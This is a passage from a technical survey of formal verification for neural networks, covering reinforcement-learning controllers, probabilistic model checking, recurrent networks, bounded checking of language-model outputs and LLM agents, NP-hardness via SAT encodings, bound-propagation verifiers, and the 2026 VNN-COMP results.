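| Pensieve | Lower the resolution after poor downloads | Proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes |
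| DeepRM | Don't wait if all resources are free and the jobs are small | Proved |
| DeepRM | Wait if no resources are free and the jobs are small | Violated |
| DeepRM | Wait if no resources are free and the jobs are large | Violated |

Aurora's network has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output. The inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten decisions: the trend in delays, the current delay relative to the lowest one seen, and the sending rate relative to the arrival rate. Consecutive states share nine of the ten sets of measurements, which keeps the queries manageable. Five copies of the network would have 150 free inputs without this overlap, but with it they have 42. The five copies still contain 240 ReLUs.

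The two liveness proofs for Aurora show that it raises its sending rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions when conditions are excellent, and lowers it at least once in any five when they are poor. But Amir and colleagues define these conditions narrowly. "Poor" means that packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive while delays stay low, as happens when equipment along the route drops packets instead of storing them. The proof for poor conditions doesn't cover congestion that causes long delays.

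The printed formulation also seems to let the next measurements take any value within these ranges, whatever rate Aurora has just chosen. This makes the proof stronger in one way, because it covers every response of the internet within the ranges. But it also means that Aurora's output barely influences its next input, and that influence is what makes a controller harder to check than a classifier.

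The proof for Pensieve is weaker than its description. With k = 1, it covers only single decisions. All eight recent downloads appear to have the same duration, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. This gives 111 cases, a grid much like FANNet's. The formula also requires only that some lower resolution be more probable than the highest one. It sets the last piece of video at the second-lowest of six resolutions, so Pensieve could jump to the second-highest and still satisfy a property meant to make it lower the resolution.

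The most useful finding was about DeepRM and required no multi-step reasoning. Amir and colleagues let the inputs for resource use take any value and proved that, if all the waiting jobs are identical, the network always assigns a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting. This implies the first DeepRM property in the table and shows that the other two fail in every case they cover. The controller has apparently learned a bias towards the second place in the queue.

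Amir and colleagues also search for invariants semi-automatically, by moving a threshold until the verification result changes. For example, Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, and a binary search over the output finds a bound on how much it can lower the rate in one decision. As in FANNet's search for a noise tolerance, this works because tightening the range can only remove violations. Each search took a few seconds.

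Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same reward, but the thresholds showed that the copies behaved differently. Some failed to lower the rate only when the highest recent ratio of sending to arrival was at least twice the lowest. For others, only the absolute size of the ratios mattered. Equal rewards in training are therefore weak evidence that two controllers will behave alike in conditions absent from training.

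A later framework, presented in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), uses the same two searches, bounded model checking and k-induction.

### Adding chance

Many controllers work in environments where failure can't be ruled out, for example because a motor sometimes breaks down or the controller itself picks its actions at random. Verification should then determine how probable a failure is.

A Markov decision process describes such an environment. In each state the controller chooses an action, and each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. Once a trained network makes all the choices, only the probabilities remain, and the result is a Markov chain. The probability Pₖ(s) of reaching a failure within k steps of state s follows from a short recursion:

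- Pₖ(s) = 1 if s is a failure;
- P₀(s) = 0 if it is not;
- otherwise, Pₖ(s) is the average of Pₖ₋₁ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that the drain of the first tank, which has the fast sensor, fails with probability 0.1 at each step and lets nothing out when it fails. From level 0, the tank reaches level 3 after three steps without needing the drain. After that, any failure pushes the level above 3. Over seven steps, this can happen at any of the last four, so the probability of exceeding level 3 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With no limit on the number of steps, it would be 100%, so for a system like this one, the probability is informative only over a fixed number of steps.

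*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) builds the chain in the most direct way. It starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the answer. COOL-MC doesn't analyze the network's weights, so it can handle any architecture, and a larger network only makes each run slower.

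| Environment | States before fixing the policy | States under the policy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Expected steps before a collision | 471 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | Expected steps before a collision | 546 |
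| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Expected steps before a collision | Failed |

In the taxi example, fixing the policy removes 97% of the states, because a trained taxi rarely leaves its routes. In collision avoidance, it removes hardly any states, but it cuts the transitions on the smallest grid from 119 million to 29 million. Without the policy, Storm ran out of memory on that grid.

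The collision counts show state explosion. The controlled agent and two obstacles can each be in any of the n² squares of an n × n grid, which makes n⁶ states. Going from 10 to 12 squares per side roughly triples the number of states, and a laptop with 8 GB of memory could not handle the larger grid. Building the chain for the smallest of the three grids took 52 minutes, while checking it took under four.

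These answers are exact for the model, but the user has to ensure that the model matches the environment in which the network was trained, because COOL-MC doesn't verify this. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medicine.

### Regions instead of states

COOL-MC needs a finite list of states, and a pole that can lean at any angle doesn't have one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore merge states into boxes. Their method, MOSAIC, works as follows:

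1. Start with a box that contains the initial states.
2. Split it until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each part.
3. For each part and each fault that could occur, compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat for k steps, stopping early wherever a box touches a failure state.
5. Compute the highest probability of failure over all choices of parts.

The second step is the input splitting described earlier. An extra layer gives a negative output exactly where the network chooses a given action, and a verifier bounds that output for each box. The last step takes the highest probability because the model no longer records where in a box the system is, so the result is an upper bound for every state in the initial box.

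In the tank with the unreliable drain, a single box from 0 to 1 becomes a box from 1 to 2 and then one from 2 to 3. If the drain fails in the third step, the next box runs from 3 to 4, which overlaps the forbidden levels, so the method counts it as a failure. This gives five chances of failure instead of four within seven steps, and an upper bound of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The bound is exact for every start in the box except 0, where the true probability is 34%.

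Bacci and Parker tested two standard problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. Within a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states (225,000 after refinement) and the cart model to about 75,000. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. For some of the pendulum's initial regions, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, which proved them safe within the horizon. But seven steps is very short compared with the networks' training runs, which lasted up to 1,000 steps.

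Controllers that choose at random are harder, because the probabilities of their actions vary from point to point within a box. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and split a region further if the range is too wide. They also allow octagons and other shapes besides boxes. These are some of their results:

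| Problem | Steps | Regions used | States | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large initial region | 20 | Boxes, reusing earlier ones | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large initial region | 20 | Octagons, reusing earlier ones | 6,273 | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control, coarse | 7 | Boxes, reusing earlier ones | 3,776 | 62% | 29 min |
| Cruise control, fine | 7 | Octagons, no reuse | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
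| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Boxes, reusing earlier ones | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 min |

("Reusing" means that a new region lying inside an earlier one is merged with it, which saves states but loosens the bound.)

A high bound is weak evidence that the controller will fail. The first two rows concern the same ball and network, and the true failure probability is zero. The 63% bound comes from combining boxes with reuse. Without reuse, boxes give a bound of 0.6%, but the model then has 23,337 states and the analysis takes 91 minutes.

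A low bound can also mislead, because it covers only the steps within the horizon. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front drives at 28 metres per second. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second, and can brake by only 1 metre per second squared. If every combination is allowed, a car that starts 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second will crash whatever the controller does. It needs a gap of 8 metres to lose the extra 4 metres per second, so it hits the car in front after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 3.1% can be valid only because the seven steps end just before the crash.

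### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a memory h from one input to the next:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

Such a network is a transition system with h as its state, even without an environment. For sequences of a fixed length, a verifier can unroll it into a feed-forward network with one copy per input, just as it unrolls a controller. For sequences of any length, the verifier needs an invariant on h. Amir and colleagues cite one verifier that infers such invariants and another that computes the reachable values of h.

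Another approach extracts a finite automaton from the network by grouping memory values that seem to lead to the same later outputs. An ordinary model checker can then search the automaton. Sometimes the automaton is exact. For example, if the first tank starts at level 0, its level is only ever 0, 1, 2 or 3, so four states are enough. But a single neuron that computes hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs of 1 and −1, can reach any count if the sequence is long enough. An automaton with a hundred states must treat two different counts as the same, so it will give a wrong output on some long sequence. A counterexample from the automaton can be replayed on the network, but a proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the two agree on every sequence, and tests on a sample of sequences can't establish that.

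### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input, so text generation is also a closed loop. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) models it as a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far. The language model supplies the probability of each next token.

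The full Markov chain is too large to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² texts of five tokens. LLMChecker keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or their number reaches a cap. It sends all the others to a terminal state that it doesn't explore further. An automatic method scores each text, for example for its sentiment or its use of male and female terms, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a certain score.

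| Model and opening words | α | States | Event within five tokens | Probability found | Least share of probability covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, "The player won because" | 0.8 | 255,085 | The text leans male | 3.65% | 33% |
| Gemma-2B, "The player won because" | 0.8 | 16,913 | The text leans male | 0.20% | 33% |
| Gemma-7B, "Lolita, light of my life," | 0.9 | 1,823 | The text closely matches the novel | 33% | 59% |
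| Gemma-2B, "Lolita, light of my life," | 0.9 | 1,843 | The text closely matches the novel | 6% | 59% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from a guarantee in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of bounded tree to compute the probability of harmful continuations in four open models. If each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, L steps keep at least αᴸ. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The guarantee does not hold if the cap on the number of tokens takes effect first.

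The probabilities found are therefore lower bounds. For Mistral-7B, the true figure could be anywhere between 3.65% and about 71%, and a result of zero wouldn't show that a model never produces such a text. The chain's terminal states already contain the discarded probability, so one more query would give the exact amount, which should accompany every result of this kind.

Discarding tokens can change the computed probability. In a small comparison on Gemma-2B with two tokens, the chain had 9,637 states with practically no cap, and the probability of a male-leaning text was 0.5%. With a cap of nine tokens, the chain had 499 states and the probability was 0.4%.

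Each result also applies to only one opening. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of a male-leaning text changed considerably. Five tokens are only a few words, and the analysis of Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours. Each further token can multiply the number of states by up to 15, the cap in that experiment. With this method, one can answer precise questions about the first words of a reply, such as whether it begins with a refusal, but not about a whole page.

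### Agents built on language models

An LLM agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as calling a program or sending a message. Researchers usually model the procedure around the language model and leave out the network itself. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the system AgentVerify represents the agent as a finite-state machine and treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, which can return any answer the machine allows.

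Suppose an agent drafts an email, asks the language model whether the draft is finished, and sends it only after a person approves. A model checker can prove that no email goes out without approval, whatever the language model outputs, provided that the real agent has no other way to send email. The checker can't prove that the agent ever finishes, because the language model may answer "not yet" forever. The checker's model of the system also leaves out what the email says. This approach suits safety rules that the surrounding program enforces, but it is of little use for rules that depend on the language model's judgement.

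Probabilities would help with the second kind, and the survey recommends a probabilistic temporal logic for agents that behave randomly. But someone would have to supply the probability of each answer in each situation, and those probabilities change with the prompt, as the "player" experiment showed.

Other recent systems use the logic of model checking without the exhaustive search. *LogicGuard* (2025) turns temporal rules into automata and checks an agent's actions against them one at a time, in household tasks and in the game Minecraft. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks the messages that negotiating agents exchange and describes this as much lighter than full model checking. Such monitors can stop a forbidden action in the current run, whatever network produced it, but they prove nothing about future runs.

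## How large a network can be checked, and choosing a method

Timeouts have limited almost every method described so far. A better encoding can let a method check larger networks before it times out, but no encoding removes the worst case, because a ReLU network can represent a Boolean satisfiability problem.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every formula. To turn a formula into a network, let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. *Reluplex* introduced building blocks like these:

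- "Not p" is 1 − p.
- "p or q" is 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q)). This is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- p − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 exactly when p is 0 or 1. Up to ½ the ReLU is inactive and the expression equals p. Above ½ it equals 1 − p.

The last block stops the verifier from using fractional inputs to satisfy clauses. Without it, setting every input to ½ would make every clause with at least two terms count as true. For example, "p or q" and "not p or not q" both equal 1 at p = q = ½.

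Consider the formula

(p or q) and (p or not q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q).

Each assignment makes one of the four clauses false, so the formula has no solution. The matching network has two outputs:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(q − p) − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(p + q − 1)

y₂ = p − ReLU(2p − 1) + q − ReLU(2q − 1)

An input solves the formula if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The output y₁ is 0 at all four corners. At (½, ½), y₁ and y₂ are both 1, so that point is not a solution. A verifier that looks for a solution must therefore return UNSAT. Without the last clause, the corner (1, 1) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so the verdict becomes SAT.

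The translation needs only one ReLU per clause and one or two per variable, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every Boolean formula quickly. Rewriting the network as a nuXmv model, a C program or an optimisation problem doesn't help, because the rewritten version still contains the formula. FANNet's whole-number grid doesn't help either, because the translation works without y₂ if each input can only be 0 or 1.

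### What NP-completeness implies in practice

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as networks grow. Training doesn't normally produce networks that encode logic puzzles, and even the puzzles can be manageable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools solved all of them. (Specialised Boolean solvers handle random formulas of this size almost instantly, so these are not the hardest puzzles one could hide in a network.)

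The result also applies only to complete methods. A sound verifier can be fast on every network if it may answer "unknown".

A counterexample is always short, but if NP ≠ coNP, a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, some true properties have no short proof. A verifier that must support its UNSAT answers with a checkable proof may therefore have to produce a very large file, however well it searches.

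Networks with other activation functions can be harder to check. Naseer and colleagues point out that the theory of transcendental functions is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question about them in exact arithmetic. The known proofs use functions such as the sine, and it is not known whether the theory is undecidable with only the exponential, which is enough to define a sigmoid. On a real device, every input has finitely many values, so an answer can always be found in principle.

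### What drives the cost

| What grows | Why the cost grows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs that vary | M inputs with 2N + 1 values each have (2N + 1)ᴹ combinations | Symbolic noise; splitting on neurons instead of inputs |
| Width of the input region | More ReLUs can switch, and bounds become looser | Input splitting |
| Undecided ReLUs | u of them allow up to 2ᵘ activation patterns | Tighter bounds, then branch and bound |
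| Numerical precision | One multiplication becomes thousands of operations on bits | Shorter words, if the device uses them; otherwise, exact arithmetic and a margin for rounding |
| Time steps | k steps require k copies of the network | Induction and invariants |

In the worst case, the amounts of computation multiply, so it matters which quantity a method reduces. FANNet+, for example, reduced the number of states but not the number of undecided ReLUs.

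The table omits the number of parameters because checking time depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs. Checking time grows exponentially with that number, while the time needed to run and bound a network grows only moderately with its size.

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, exploits this to make verification problems harder. It takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network with more undecided ReLUs. For example, if the argument z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is always active and outputs z. The expression

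2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs can switch. The function is the same, while the number of patterns the verifier may have to consider has doubled. (It hasn't quadrupled, because one of the two ReLUs is active exactly when the other is not.) In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter set, which includes some of the original networks. The third-placed tool overall, PyRAT, solved 94.

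### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful verifiers avoid listing activation patterns by computing bounds that hold for many patterns at once. They split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Take the small network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½)

with x between −1 and 1, and the property that y is never negative. Both ReLUs can switch.

If the argument z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

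αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound y from below, the verifier takes the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second, which is subtracted. The second argument ranges from −1½ to ½, so its upper line is (x + 1)/4, and

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/4.

The quality of this bound depends on α:

| α | Lowest value of the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
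| 0 | −½ |
| ¼ | −¼ |

Even with the best slope, ¼, the bound is negative, so the verifier branches on the first ReLU, and this one split proves the property. If the first ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0, so the second ReLU is inactive too and y is 0. If the first ReLU is active, x lies between 0 and 1, and the second ReLU's input ranges only from −½ to ½. This lowers the second ReLU's upper line to x/2, so y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative.

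The α in α,β-CROWN is the slope, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. The β accounts for branch conditions. In the example, the condition "this ReLU is active" directly narrows the range of x, but for a neuron in a deeper layer, the condition z ≥ 0 usually doesn't produce a smaller box of inputs. The verifier instead subtracts βz from its lower bound, for some β ≥ 0. This can only lower the bound where z is non-negative, so the bound remains valid for this branch. It raises the bound where z is negative, but those inputs aren't in the branch. The verifier searches for the β that makes the minimum over the whole box as high as possible.

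This approach scales better than a general solver because computing the bounds is mainly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast, and a verifier can process many branches at the same time. The verifier can also stop working on a branch as soon as the bound proves the property there, without finding the network's exact minimum, and it never needs to split most ReLUs.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, shows roughly how much can be proved with bounds alone, without branching. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, then tries to prove the property with optimised bounds, and stops if that fails. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but only 544 of those were proofs. By comparison, α,β-CROWN completed 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple also gave 14 incorrect answers, all on the logic puzzles.

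### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 problems solved, or 94%. In second place, with 92%, was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built over two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 79%. All three ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

The ACAS Xu set contains 186 problems: P1 to P4 on all 45 networks, and six other properties on one network each. The three leading tools solved all of them within the 116-second limit. The published results seem to list the properties in order, since that order puts the violations of P3 and P4 on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, as expected. If so, PyRAT proved P1 on each of the 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, not counting about 7.5 seconds to start up. The hardest problems took longer. Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT took about 13 seconds on P2 for network 3_3, and PyRAT took 25 seconds on P2 for network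 4_2.

FANNet+, by contrast, timed out after two hours on P1 for all 45 networks. Naseer and colleagues were not trying to compare speed, and the machines differ, but the gap is too large for hardware to explain.

The new results also bear on two older disagreements. Eleven tools proved that P4 holds on network 2_2, where FANNet+ had reported a violation. P2 fails on 39 networks, whereas Reluplex reported violations on 40 in the comparison with FANNet+. At least one of those 40 violations must therefore be wrong or concern a slightly different version of P2.

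### Sizes on a common footing

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 141 | 5 | FANNet+: under 1 second per sample, probably for whole-number noise only |
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 | Two tools solved all 80 problems |
| Heart disease | 622 | 4 | FANNet+: 4 to 15 seconds per sample, with the same restriction |
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | Three tools solved all 186 problems |
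| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems |

(The 80-fold increase in parameters that Naseer and colleagues claim for FANNet+ matches the other published count for the leukaemia network, 160. Compared with 141 parameters, ACAS Xu is 94 times larger.)

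VGG16 has about a million times as many parameters as the leukaemia network. With the standard layout, it has about 13.6 million ReLUs, more than the "few million neurons" beyond which Manino and colleagues consider verification a challenge. But some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the ReLUs fixed. The results give little indication of what would happen if every pixel could change by a visible amount.

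The drone controller has fewer parameters than the heart-disease network, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck completed any proofs for it. Its properties cover a large set of states rather than a small region around one example.

Success rates also depend on how the problems are chosen. The 2026 tools had some of their worst results on a set of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems (63.3%). Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, chose the problems by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and it had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds. On the complete test sets for the same six networks, it had timed out on only 5% of 60,000 problems. The easiest cases for the photograph classifiers in the table were also removed beforehand.

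An unusually high score can be a sign of incorrect results. On two small vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while none of the other tools completed more than α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT may have a better method for this architecture, but it also received ten penalties for incorrect results elsewhere. The competition results aren't enough to tell whether ACT's proofs are sound, because the designers of this set had removed the images for which they could find a violation. With few or no known violations left, a false claim of "safe" would probably go unnoticed.

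Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output is wrong by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The reference output still comes from one particular program, which rounds instead of using exact arithmetic.

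### When a general model checker is worth its cost

A general model checker can do things that most dedicated verifiers can't. It accepts temporal properties, such as "after an alarm, the valve stays open until someone resets it", and it can describe the network and the surrounding system in one model and one language. A software model checker also follows the exact semantics of the program, including rounding, memory access and conversions between number types. A proof about an idealised network can't rule out conversion errors, one of which, according to Manino and colleagues, contributed to the loss of a rocket worth $370 million.

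FANNet and FANNet+ use none of these advantages, so a dedicated verifier or a plain loop over all noise vectors is the better choice for the problems they address.

Where the advantages of model checking do matter, the main objection is the limited size of the networks it can handle. Software verifiers gave correct verdicts on only 11% of the runs in NeuroCodeBench, and they have trouble with operations that every network needs. In an earlier study that Manino and colleagues cite, the verifiers couldn't prove that two matrix multiplication algorithms are equivalent beyond dimensions of 10 × 10 × 10.

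Dedicated verifiers are also beginning to handle a wider range of problems. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows properties that involve several networks or use the same network more than once, which should be enough to state a bounded search over a fixed number of steps. In another set of problems, verifiers perform the induction step for controllers by checking whether a learned safety certificate is invariant, meaning that no step can lead from a state it classifies as safe to one it doesn't. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems.

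For controllers, it therefore makes sense to combine model checking with a dedicated verifier. Model checking methods such as unrolling and induction reduce a question about behaviour over time to questions about single steps, which the verifier answers. The whiRL project already works this way. For code, there is no equally good substitute yet. Even if a proof in exact arithmetic leaves a margin for rounding, someone has to bound the rounding error and check the rest of the program separately.

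### Networks the size of language models

No complete verdict appears to exist for a network the size of a current language model. The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, is about one-fiftieth the size of Mistral-7B, which is small by current standards. Language models are also hard to verify because they are transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values together, and linear bounds on such products are loose. The two vision transformers in the competition have only about 70,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one type of layer to make verification easier.

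Work on language so far mostly verifies networks smaller than a language model. In the safeNLP set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network of about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks that the separate network gives the same answer for every point in a box around the paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems. But a proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

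Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that aims to provide an abstract domain, a way of enclosing sets of values, for large GPT models. An abstract domain can support sound proofs, but it doesn't give a complete verdict by itself.

Even a complete verifier would need a property to check. "The aircraft is straight ahead and close" can be written as ranges for five numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the answer is harmful", so a proof would depend on a second model to judge the text, and that model can make mistakes.

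### Choosing a method

The sizes below come from published experiments that succeeded or from rough estimates based on simple arithmetic. A particular network may be much easier or harder to check.

| Task | Method | Verdict obtainable | Realistic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number noise on a few inputs | Run the network on every combination | Exact for the grid | Up to about a billion combinations for a small network |
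| Safety over ranges of a few inputs | Dedicated verifier that splits the inputs | Proof or counterexample, usually in exact arithmetic | Over 10,000 parameters, in seconds |
| Robustness of an image classifier | Dedicated verifier that branches on neurons | Proof or counterexample, with timeouts on hard images | A few million parameters; over 100 million for some properties |
| Bias, or how often noise causes errors | Random sampling from a stated distribution | Estimate with a margin of error | Any network that can run many times |
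| Finding violations in network code | CBMC, with every counterexample replayed on the device | Counterexample | Single layers and some small networks |
| Proving a property of network code | ESBMC, with a second verifier as a check | Proof for that code and mathematical library | Single layers and networks of a few hundred parameters |
| Behaviour of a controller over unlimited time | Induction, with a dedicated verifier for each step | Proof, if someone finds a suitable invariant | A few thousand parameters and a few state variables |
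| Probability that a controller fails, with finitely many states | COOL-MC | Exact probability for the model | One to two million states, with a network of any architecture |
| Probability that a controller fails, with continuous states | Regions, as in MOSAIC | Upper bound | Three layers of 64 neurons, over about seven steps |
| Rules that the program around a network enforces | General model checker that lets the network return anything | Proof that holds whatever the network does | A network of any size; state explosion limits the program |
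| First words of a language model's reply | Tree of the most probable tokens | Lower bound on a probability | About five tokens |
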